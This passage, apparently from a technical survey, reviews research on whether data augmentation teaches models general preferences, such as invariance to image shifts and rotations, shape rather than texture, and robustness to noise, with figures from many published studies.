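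BERT's accuracy on IMDb film reviews was 91.5% without augmentation, 93.2% with human edits and 95.4% with CoBA. On SNLI the figures were 86.2%, 88.0% and 90.1%. Both test sets resemble the training data, so a shortcut can still work on them. On human-edited film reviews, CoBA raised accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2%. An automated method that makes minimal edits reached 86.1%, so CoBA's looser rewriting added little there. The 52.3% baseline is also surprisingly low, since Kaushik's BERT scored 86.1% on edited reviews after training on only 3,400 originals.

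To measure out-of-distribution performance, Jin and colleagues trained a model on IMDb and tested it on SST-2, another set of film reviews. CoBA raised the score from 63.2 to 83.2. But AugGPT, in which ChatGPT writes varied examples without targeting any shortcut, reached 83.0, so most of the gain may come from variety. The score is an AUROC, which measures how well a model's scores separate two groups, and one of the comparison figures comes from a benchmark on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The score may therefore not measure how well the model recognises sentiment.

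CoBA's rewrites change many features at once. In one example, the original premise has a woman talking on a cellphone in front of blue railings, and the hypothesis is that she is discussing plans with her boyfriend. In the new pair, a man is on the phone by the railings, and the hypothesis is that he is in a new car. The label changes from neutral to contradiction, but so do the person's sex, the location and the topic of the call. Changing more features makes the edits less likely to miss one that was meant to change. But the edits no longer hold everything irrelevant constant, which was the original reason for editing examples.

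Language models can also cheaply produce edits in languages with few human editors. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that training on such edits generally made models more robust across all the languages tested on SIB200, a topic classification dataset. The robustness test used label-changing edits written by people, so the result doesn't show whether the training also helps on unedited texts.

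## Shifted and rotated images

Shifting or rotating an image takes much less judgment than making label-changing edits to a text, which requires someone to decide which parts of the text determine the answer. A program can produce altered images that cover every position or angle that matters. Designers want the model to be invariant to an object's position and orientation, and if augmentation can teach any general preference, it should be able to teach this one.

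### One-pixel changes

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six convolutional networks that had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images. The networks had trained on random crops of each photograph, so they were as likely to see an image as the same image moved by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 test photographs, made two versions of each that differed by one pixel, and counted how often a network's top answer changed. They made the pairs in four ways:

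- cutting a random square out of the photograph, as in training, and moving the square diagonally by one pixel
- shrinking the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placing it on a black background and moving it by one pixel
- doing the same, but filling the background with colours blended from the photograph
- leaving the shrunken photograph in place and enlarging it by one pixel

People cannot see the difference between the two versions, but the networks often changed their answers. One copy of ResNet50, a widely used design, changed its answer for 14% of the crops and 29% of the photographs on black. A second copy, from another software library, changed its answer for 6% and 20%. Every image got the same small change, unlike in an adversarial attack, where someone searches for the change most likely to fool a network.

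An obvious objection is that the networks had never trained on small photographs against black backgrounds. Azulay and Weiss responded by distinguishing full invariance from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and a shifted copy of it, while a partially invariant system does so only for patterns that appear in its training set or resemble ones that do. The networks lacked full invariance, but this could have been due to either the architecture or the augmentation, so Azulay and Weiss examined each separately.

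### The architecture's part in the failure

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so shifting the image should shift their responses by the same amount. Each filter's total response over the whole image should then stay the same, provided the network keeps every response. Most networks subsample, keeping only some responses, such as every second one, to save computation. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's ear is exactly at its centre, and the network keeps only the responses at even-numbered pixels. Moving the ear by one pixel from an even-numbered position then removes the response. In one of the six networks, the repeated subsampling amounts to keeping one position in 60 in each direction, so the architecture guarantees exact invariance for only one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts.

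Engineers normally prevent this problem by blurring a signal before subsampling it. Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show why blurring isn't enough in a neural network. In the example, a filter gives a single response of 1 at the fourth of seven positions. If the image moves by one pixel, the response moves to the third position.

| Step | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
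| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 (total 8) | 1 6 1 0 (total 8) |
| Values of 5 or less set to zero | 0 0 0 0 (total 0) | 0 6 0 0 (total 6) |

Blurring makes the totals equal after subsampling, but applying a threshold makes them differ again, and neural networks apply such thresholds in almost every layer. Networks that other researchers had retrained with blurring still changed their answers for about 15% of the photographs on a black background.

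Azulay and Weiss made a small network perfectly invariant to shifts by removing subsampling altogether. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the invariance held even for pictures resized to a size that wasn't in the training data. The network was about as accurate as a similar one with subsampling (about 80%). This approach would take too much computation for large images.

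### What the augmentation taught

Subsampling removes the guarantee of invariance, but a network could still learn invariance through smooth filters whose responses survive subsampling. Azulay and Weiss point out that the training loss does not require such filters, even with random crops, which might be expected to encourage them, because it measures errors only on the training images and their shifted copies.

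ImageNet makes the gap wider because photographers tend to frame their subjects in the same way. Nearly all its pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can fit these without learning how to classify a small terrier in a corner. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the photographs, the newer networks changed their answers about 10% of the time at close to the training size and about 30% at 100 pixels.

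They also measured how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, this time using only crops, which the networks had trained on. The networks' answers almost never changed for the most typical photographs but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. This largely answers the objection about black backgrounds, because the networks' answers changed on unusual photographs even when the type of change was familiar.

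A controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 gave the same result. Azulay and Weiss trained three ResNet50 networks, one without augmentation, one on pictures shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on pictures enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation increased invariance mainly for pictures made in the same way as the added ones. They saw no evidence that the networks had generalised to shifts in general. The partial invariance the networks learned is reliable only when new images resemble the training images.

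### From digits to clothing

In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) trained one set of networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another on FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same size and format. Both training sets included every picture at four angles, 90 degrees apart. The set of all transformed versions of an input is called its orbit, so each orbit here had four members. Lyle and colleagues measured how much a network's output varied within an orbit. For an invariant network, this variation would be zero.

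The outputs varied little on new pictures of the kind used in training. On the other dataset, the amount of variation differed much more between runs. As the networks trained on digits became less sensitive to the rotation of digits, they became more sensitive to the rotation of clothing. Part of that increase may come from training in general, since an untrained network tends to give similar outputs for every input. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the networks having learned to ignore rotation.

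Lyle and colleagues also prove that augmentation does produce full invariance in one setting, a linear model with a strictly convex loss (one with a single lowest point). For example, suppose each picture has only two pixels and the transformation swaps them. The model's output is w₁ times the first pixel plus w₂ times the second. The only training picture is (3, 1), and its correct output is 8. Without augmentation, many pairs of weights fit. For instance, w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = 0.5 give 8 for (3, 1) but 4 for the swapped picture (1, 3).

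Augmentation adds (1, 3) with the same target, so the squared loss becomes

(3w₁ + w₂ − 8)² + (w₁ + 3w₂ − 8)².

Exchanging w₁ and w₂ only reverses the order of the two terms, so it leaves the loss unchanged. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so exchanging the best weights must give the same solution. The two weights are therefore equal, and here both are 2. The model gives the same output for any picture and its swapped copy, including pictures unlike the one it trained on. For example, it gives 12 for both (10, −4) and (−4, 10).

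This argument fails for most neural networks because their loss is not convex in their weights and can have many equally good solutions. A network can fit the four versions of a training digit with four separate sets of features, in which case it may not treat the four versions of a shoe alike.

When the transformations are known, Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging the model's outputs over all transformed versions of an image at test time, even if the model was trained with augmentation. With four rotations, the average is exactly the same for every rotated version of the image, but computing it requires running the model four times per image. When there are too many versions to run, the average can only be approximated.

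### Learned and built-in invariance

Networks can also have invariance built into their architecture by sharing weights across transformed versions of an input. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, used such a network as a standard for judging what augmentation teaches. They compared it with an ordinary five-layer network trained with augmentation, and with a third network whose loss also penalized different outputs for different versions of an image. The training set had 10,000 digits and left out 9s, which look like 6s when rotated upside down.

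Besides accuracy, the researchers compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the network's answer. They rotated the maps for all versions of an image back to the same orientation and measured their similarity. A score of 1 meant that the network relied on the same parts of the digit every time.

| Transformation | Method | Accuracy | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rotations | Built in | 94.6% | 1.00 |
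| Four rotations | Augmentation | 94.0% | 0.17 |
| Four rotations | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 |
| Three sideways shifts | Built in | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| Three sideways shifts | Augmentation | 96.2% | 0.57 |
| Three sideways shifts | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.95 |

The network trained with augmentation was almost as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, and its final class probabilities also changed little when an image was rotated. But its saliency maps for rotated copies had little in common, which suggests that it had learned different features for each angle. Saliency maps are indirect evidence of how a network works internally, so the results on unfamiliar images matter more.

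Moskalev and colleagues blended the digits with pictures of clothing in increasing proportions. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly, even when the images were still mostly digits. The network with built-in invariance and the one with the penalty both stayed close to invariant.

The penalty reduced accuracy by 6 points for rotations and 3 for shifts. Moskalev and colleagues suggest that a network can easily satisfy the penalty by becoming less sensitive to all changes, including those that distinguish one digit from another. Their proof covers only a linear network and shows only that the penalty cannot increase the network's maximum sensitivity. Their measurements on trained networks support the explanation better, because every version of the penalty they tried made the network much less sensitive to its input overall. The penalty therefore gave the network a more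 general invariance than augmentation did, but partly by discarding information the task needed.

### Small networks that kept their invariance

Not every experiment has found such a rapid loss. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, set out to explain Moskalev's results mathematically. They studied networks with several layers but no thresholds or other nonlinear steps, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix. A narrow middle layer limits which matrices the network can represent. The set of allowed solutions is therefore no longer convex, which makes the problem harder than the one Lyle and colleagues solved.

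Duan and Montúfar prove that with squared-error loss, training on fully augmented data has the same best solution as building the invariance into the network. Every other point where training could stall is also invariant, and none is a local minimum. In a test on reduced MNIST digits, weights that must be equal in an invariant network converged to nearly equal values.

Duan and Montúfar then tried small nonlinear networks with one hidden layer of 7 or 15 units. After training each network on rotated digits, they tested it on images of random noise. Its outputs varied not much more across rotated copies of a noise image than across rotated copies of a digit, and they conclude that the learned invariance is fairly robust. Invariance was stronger with 5,000 training digits than with 1,000, and much stronger with 7 hidden units than with 15.

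Network size relative to the data may explain the disagreement with Moskalev and colleagues. The networks with 7 and 15 hidden units have roughly 1,400 and 3,100 weights and were trained on 20,000 images (5,000 digits at four angles). Moskalev's network had 230,000 parameters for 40,000 images. A network with few weights can't learn separate features for each angle, so it is closer to the linear case, where one solution has to work for the whole orbit. Duan and Montúfar's comparison of network sizes supports this. But the studies also used different loss functions and measures of invariance, and testing on random noise differs from testing on clothing, so nobody has isolated the cause.

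### Averages over many networks

An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random weights and whose outputs are averaged. It can have an invariance that its individual networks lack. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that an ensemble trained with full augmentation is equivariant, meaning that its output changes in step with its input. For example, if a picture of a cell is rotated, the outline the model draws around the cell rotates with it. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

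The proof concerns an idealised ensemble with infinitely many members, each infinitely wide. In that limit, the average prediction has an exact formula based on a kernel, a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are to a given architecture. For ordinary fully connected networks and rotations, the argument has three steps:

1. Turning two images by the same angle does not change their similarity. Comparing a rotated test image with the training images therefore gives the same results as comparing the original test image with training images turned the opposite way.
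2. The augmented training set contains every image at every angle. Turning the whole set gives back the same images in a different order, with the same labels.
3. The order of the training images doesn't affect the prediction, so the rotated test image gets the same prediction as the original.

None of these steps requires the test image to resemble the training images, so an ensemble trained on digits would produce the same output for a shoe at every angle. The result also holds throughout training. It is trivial before training because the average output is zero for every input.

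*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024), by Nordenfors and Flinth, extends the result to networks of ordinary width. It also covers training on small random batches with randomly chosen transformations, which is how augmentation is usually done in practice. The proof assumes that the random starting weights are not biased toward any orientation, and it places a condition on the architecture. Roughly, every starting network then has equally likely counterparts that differ from it only by a rotation. Training on a fully rotated dataset preserves that relation, so the differences between counterparts cancel when their outputs are averaged.

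A real ensemble has a limited number of members, so the cancellation is incomplete. Augmentation also cannot cover every angle of a continuous rotation. Gerken and Kessel bound the resulting errors and report that small ensembles were still competitive with other methods on a physics simulation, pictures of clothing and microscope images of tissue.

These proofs are compatible with the failures on clothing because Lyle and Moskalev tested single networks, and Gerken and Kessel state that the individual members of an ensemble are not equivariant. Augmentation can thus produce a general invariance across many training runs without producing it in any one network. The ensemble would give consistent answers about a shoe, but the proofs don't guarantee that those answers would be correct.

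### Rotations seen for only some classes

The ensemble results assume that every training image appears at every angle. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) rotated each MNIST digit to evenly spaced angles, but left the upright copies of one digit, such as 5, out of the training set. The networks saw 5s at all the other angles and every other digit at all angles. Perin and Deny then tested them on upright 5s, and repeated the experiment with each digit in turn.

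This tests inductive bias in the strict sense, because the training data do not determine the label of an upright 5. A learner biased toward rotation-invariant rules would label it correctly, because rotating a digit never changes its label in the training data.

Perin and Deny tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With 8 angles, 45 degrees apart, all three did about as well on ordinary new images as on the training images but much worse on the missing pose. Some networks generalise suddenly long after fitting their training data, so Perin and Deny continued training for more than 1,000 passes through the dataset, but accuracy on the missing pose did not improve.

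Accuracy did rise with the number of angles, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly. They could do this without learning a general rule about rotation. With 72 angles, for instance, the nearest training copies of an upright 5 would be only 5 degrees away and look almost the same. Accuracy also rose gradually, with no point at which the networks seemed to learn the general rule.

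### A kernel theory of the failure

Perin and Deny explain these results with the same kind of kernel that Gerken and Kessel used, which predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images. Whether the network classifies a missing pose correctly then depends on two quantities:

- Class separation is how far apart the orbits of two classes are. Greater separation makes it less likely that the missing pose will resemble the wrong class.
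- Orbit density is how close together the versions of one image are. In a dense orbit, the missing pose has near neighbours with the correct label.

The exact formula applies to two images from different classes, labelled +1 and −1, each in the same number of poses, with the poses arranged so that the classes alternate around a ring. The smallest useful example has two poses of each image, or four points in all. Let a be the similarity between the two poses of the same image, and b the similarity between neighbouring points, which belong to different classes. Each point has similarity 1 to itself.

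The table of similarities among the four points has four eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the kernel represents different patterns around the ring. They are 1 + a + 2b for a constant pattern, 1 − a for each of two slower patterns, and 1 + a − 2b for the pattern that alternates at every step. The labels follow the alternating pattern. If one point is missing from training, the error in predicting its label is

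error = (1 ÷ alternating eigenvalue) ÷ (average of 1 ÷ each of the four eigenvalues).

The prediction equals the correct label times (1 − error), so it has the right sign when the error is below 1. The similarities below are made up for illustration, and the missing point's correct label is +1.

| Case | a (same image) | b (other class) | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.82 | −0.82 (wrong) |
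| Greater class separation | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.87 | +0.13 (right) |
| Greater orbit density | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.35 | +0.65 (right) |

In the first case, the missing pose is more similar to the two points of the other class than to the remaining point of its own class. Either moving the classes apart or bringing the two poses of the same image closer together corrects the prediction. Adding more angles to a real orbit brings its poses closer together.

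The formula depends only on similarities between images and has no term for the same rotation operation connecting the versions of every digit. In the full experiment, the complete set of rotated 4s or 7s therefore does not help a network infer how an upright 5 should look. Those images matter only as examples of other classes that the upright 5 might resemble. Rotation is a particularly hard case because it can change an image's pixels so much. Perin and Deny note that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

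This also explains why their result is compatible with networks' known tendency to find simple solutions. Studies of that tendency usually define a simple function as a smooth one, whose output changes little between similar inputs. A rule that ignores rotation is simple to describe, but it must give the same answer for very different inputs.

The theory predicted the networks' behaviour reasonably well. For pairs of rotated digits, its errors closely followed those of exact kernel predictions and, more roughly, those of trained networks of ordinary width. Perin and Deny then extended it to all ten digits by averaging over pairs, using 13 original images of each digit. The predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as a trained network's did.

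This result required several approximations. Real digits do not alternate neatly around a ring, so the researchers averaged the similarities to make them fit. The fit was worst for a convolutional network that averages its filter responses over the whole image. This network had low errors on missing rotations, which the researchers cannot fully explain. They suggest that it detects small local patterns shared by the different poses. The same network made no errors on shifted digits, as expected, because its architecture makes it invariant to shifts.

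A more basic limitation is that the kernel stays fixed throughout training. In real networks it can change as they learn new features, and Perin and Deny cite evidence that it changes quickly in the first few passes through the data. They accept that networks might learn symmetries in this way with other datasets, architectures or starting weights. Their claim that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry is therefore well supported for the networks they tested but a conjecture for larger ones. As evidence that the problem persisted in 2025, they cite Ollikka and colleagues, who found that people still recognised objects in unusual poses better than leading vision networks and most vision-language models did.

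### Common and rare classes

Many real datasets have a less clear-cut version of the same gap, because some classes have thousands of examples and others only a handful. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks apply an invariance learned on common classes to rare ones. They used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. In one version of the dataset, they rotated each character by a random angle. In the others, they varied the background brightness or stroke thickness. Each training image appeared in only one altered form, so the networks had to learn the invariance from differences between images.

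The experiments measured invariance by how far the predicted class probabilities moved when a test image changed in the same way. Across 30 training sets for each kind of change, networks were close to invariant for the largest classes and became steadily less so as classes got smaller. Showing the rare classes more often late in training helped somewhat, but networks were still less invariant for smaller classes.

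In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only how many altered versions each class had. The model was again less invariant on classes with fewer altered versions, which identified the shortage of altered versions as the main cause. Repeating the same few images cannot fix this because it adds no new angles or backgrounds.

To address this, they trained a separate model to imitate the alterations without giving it the images' class labels, then used it to produce new versions of the rare characters. The generated images looked suitably varied even for the smallest class, and training on them made the classifier more invariant for that class. On other unbalanced datasets, including one of traffic signs, combining this method with more frequent sampling of rare classes improved average accuracy across classes.

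The generating model could evidently apply what it had learned from common classes to rare ones, although the classifier did not. This may be because the generating model's task was to alter images, so it had to represent the alteration itself. The classifier still needed examples of the altered rare characters, so the remedy gave it coverage of those cases rather than a general preference. Zhou and colleagues did not try the remedy on rotation, because they knew of no similar generating model that had learned to rotate images.

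### Invariance from natural variation

Objects in photographs already vary in position, size and lighting before augmentation. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) tried to separate the effects of this natural variation, augmentation and architecture. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a vision transformer on ImageNet, with and without the standard augmentation of random crops and mirror flips. They then measured how far each model's internal representation of a photograph moved when the photograph changed, relative to the distance between the representations of two unrelated photographs.

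Training made both the convolutional network and the vision transformer more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and lighting, even without augmentation. The standard augmentation made them slightly more invariant to shifts and barely changed their invariance to size, although its random crops vary both position and size. The vision transformer was only somewhat more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network, both before and after training.

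Training made the networks less invariant to rotation. To explain this, Bouchacourt and colleagues examined which changes best turn one photograph into another of the same class. Changes in appearance, such as colour and lighting, accounted for much of the variation within ImageNet's classes, while rotation accounted for little. Networks became more invariant to the changes that the data contained and less invariant to those it lacked. The important kinds of variation also differed between classes, but standard augmentation applies the same changes to every class.

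Augmentation still had a large effect on accuracy. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet photographs that were not in its training set.

| Augmentation in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Central crops of random size | 67.8% |
| Shifts of up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Crops of random size and position | 70.1% |

Random crops raised accuracy by 6.6 points but added little to the measured invariance, so it would be mostly wrong to take the gain as proof that the network had learned to ignore position and size. However, the comparison covers only crops and flips, which mostly repeat kinds of variation already in ImageNet. Bouchacourt and colleagues did not test whether adding a kind that ImageNet lacks, such as large rotations, would have contributed more.

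## Making image classifiers use shape instead of texture

Crops and flips mostly repeat variation that ImageNet already has, but repainting a photograph in the style of a painting adds a kind it lacks, in which an object keeps its normal shape but has the wrong surface. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues trained a network on such images to make it recognise objects by shape (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). This is the best-known apparent success of augmentation in changing what a model relies on, though later work has disputed how to measure the change and what it achieves.

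### The cue-conflict test

Many researchers had assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects, but other findings suggested that they mostly recognise textures, such as fur. To find out which was right, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which the shape and texture come from different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface patterns of another. The test has 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, from 16 everyday classes such as cats, clocks and trucks.

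The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two classes:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network is tested on 100 images and gives the shape's class for 12, the texture's class for 48 and some other class for 40. Its shape bias is the shape answers divided by the shape and texture answers combined, 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. If retraining reduces the texture answers to 3 and leaves the shape answers at 12, shape bias rises to 80%, although the network recognises no more shapes than before. A higher score can therefore mean better use of shape, worse use of texture or both.

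People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Researchers have since used the score to evaluate many ways of changing a network, including transplanting part of a network.

### Training on repainted photographs

To raise the score, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from about 79,000. Because the choice is random, the painting's brushwork cannot predict the label. The repainted images keep the object's shape but not its usual texture, so they are intended-only examples in the terms of the four-rule example. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images so that the network could not succeed by learning the quirks of one method.

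They checked that texture was no longer enough by training a network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%.

ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on the repainted images. It also scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs by the same five-guess measure, without having trained on any. A network trained on photographs scored only 16.4% on repainted images.

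The next table shows ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only the best guess, and a score for locating objects in another set of photographs.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs alone | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network with a shape bias of 81% was trained only on repainted images and lost 16 points of accuracy on photographs. The most accurate network finished its training on photographs, where texture was again a useful cue, so its accuracy does not show how much of its shape bias it kept.

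The network trained on repainted images also did better than the ordinary one on almost every kind of distorted image, including noisy and low-contrast ones, though it hadn't trained on any of these distortions. The exception was blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to the network's use of shape.

### What ordinary augmentations do

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether less artificial changes to photographs would have the same effect. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with various augmentations, each applied to half the images, and measured shape bias with the images from Geirhos and colleagues. The baseline already included random crops.

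| Added to random crops | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Quarter and half turns | 19.4% | 10.8% | 45.1% | 75.7% |
| Masking part of the image | 21.4% | 12.3% | 45.2% | 76.9% |
| Edge filter | 24.8% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 71.2% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
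| Noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |

The edge filter barely changed how often the network named the shape. Most of its effect on the score came from fewer texture answers, which is why it matters to count shape and texture answers separately.

Random crops had the opposite effect, making networks rely more on texture. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 28.4% when trained on central crops and 19.5% when trained on random crops, and the other three networks in the comparison also became more biased towards texture. A random crop could be as small as 8% of the photograph, so it often cut through an object's outline but left textures such as fur recognizable. Engineers routinely use random crops to improve accuracy, and here they raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6%.

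Combining the useful changes had a much larger effect. Shape bias reached 48.7% with colour distortion, blur, noise and crops that kept at least 64% of the photograph. Applying the changes to more of the images and training three times as long raised shape bias to 62.2%. The share of shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so this network did recognise many more shapes. Its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on human-drawn sketches but fell to 71.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

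Hermann and colleagues also tested whether convolutional networks find texture easier to learn than shape. They trained networks from scratch on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training for the large letter. The researchers concluded that the texture bias comes mainly from ImageNet, not from the networks. Letters are a favourable case for shape, though, because their outlines vary less than those of animals such as cats, which change with pose.

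Architecture made some difference. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had less texture bias, but networks designed to resemble the human visual system and networks that use attention instead of convolution didn't differ much from ordinary ones. Hermann and colleagues could also extract more shape information from a network's later layers than its answers reflected. As with BERT and grammar, the network represented the intended feature but made little use of it.

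### Does shape bias make networks robust?

Repainting training images changes a network's use of shape and also exposes it to a variety of styles. Either could explain why the network handles distorted images better. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects by training networks on edge drawings extracted from photographs by a program. The drawings preserve shape and remove texture without adding a variety of styles.

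The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes and a small ResNet. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs. The table's counts are out of 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from them. The last column is the average accuracy over 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and frost.

| Images added in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
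|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge drawings classified images by shape more often than the one trained on repainted photographs, but it was less robust than the network trained without augmentation. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

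Their claim that edge drawings increase shape bias more than repainting depends on the measure. It holds for the number of shape answers and for a test in which they shuffled pieces of an image to destroy its shape. By the usual ratio, the network trained on drawings scored lower than the one trained on repainted images, because it also gave more texture answers. The main conclusion holds either way, since the most robust network had the lowest shape bias of the augmented networks by both measures.

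The drawings may have done less for robustness partly because they had less influence at the end of training. Drawings look so unlike photographs that training on both lowered accuracy, so in the final stage the researchers weighted errors on drawings one hundredth as much as errors on photographs, while repainted photographs kept full weight.

Mummadi and colleagues also retrained only the layers that rescale a network's features, leaving its filters unchanged. When they retrained these layers on repainted photographs, the ordinary network gave the shape answer for 130 of 400 cue-conflict images, up from 63. Retraining them on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43% to 77%. Much of augmentation's effect may therefore come from reweighting features that the network already has.

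Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) used edges differently in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* and reached a different conclusion. They cut a photograph into four pieces, shuffled them and laid an edge drawing of another object on top. The network had to name the object in the drawing. This method raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 77.1% and reduced its error score on corrupted images from 75.0 to 58.5. Across several models, those that represented shape more strongly were also more robust, and the researchers credit shape for the improvement.

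However, their training images resemble the blend of drawings and photographs that worked best for Mummadi and colleagues, so the variety of appearances could also explain the result. The gain in shape recognition was uneven. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 35.6% on edge images but stayed at 54.4% on silhouettes. Accuracy on silhouettes improved for some other networks, most for a mid-sized vision transformer.

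Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, reviewed the dispute and compared 39 augmentations on 100 ImageNet classes, testing each network on 17 altered datasets. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on the five datasets that change an image's style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and fell on the twelve with noise, blur and similar damage. They advise improving robustness directly instead of aiming for shape bias.

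The link with style comes partly from the test itself, because one of the five style datasets is the cue-conflict set used to compute shape bias. The review also found that some augmentations raised both ordinary accuracy and robustness. Shifting images sideways, for example, raised accuracy from 89.1% to 92.2% and robustness from 38.9% to 42.8%. But each augmented training set was twice the size of the baseline's, and all the networks made the same number of passes through their training sets, so longer training may account for some of these gains.

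### Noise of one kind and another

Training on repainted images made classifiers more robust to distortions they hadn't trained on, which is notable because training on distortions had transferred so badly. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on the same 16 everyday classes, each with one type of distortion. Every copy beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but on other distortions the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt performance in others.

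The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on images with uniform noise, and training on uniform noise helped just as little with salt-and-pepper noise.

Training on more types of images did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every type of image in the experiment except those with uniform noise, and another on every type except those with salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on all eight types it had trained on, but accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

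So the networks had learned to handle particular distortions without learning to ignore noise in general. The comparison with repainting suggests that the number of augmentations matters less than what they vary. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that repainting works because it varies the images' appearance widely while keeping them fairly close to natural images. That would explain why eight simple distortions achieved less, though neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

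### Removing one shortcut among several

Texture is only one of the shortcuts in ImageNet. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces two tests of how a method that targets one shortcut affects a model's reliance on the others.

The first, UrbanCars, has artificial pictures of two classes of car, city cars such as sedans and country cars such as trucks. Each car appears against a city or country background, beside another object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of every combination. A model's reliance on the background is the drop in its accuracy when only the background doesn't match the car's class. Its reliance on the object is measured the same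 way.

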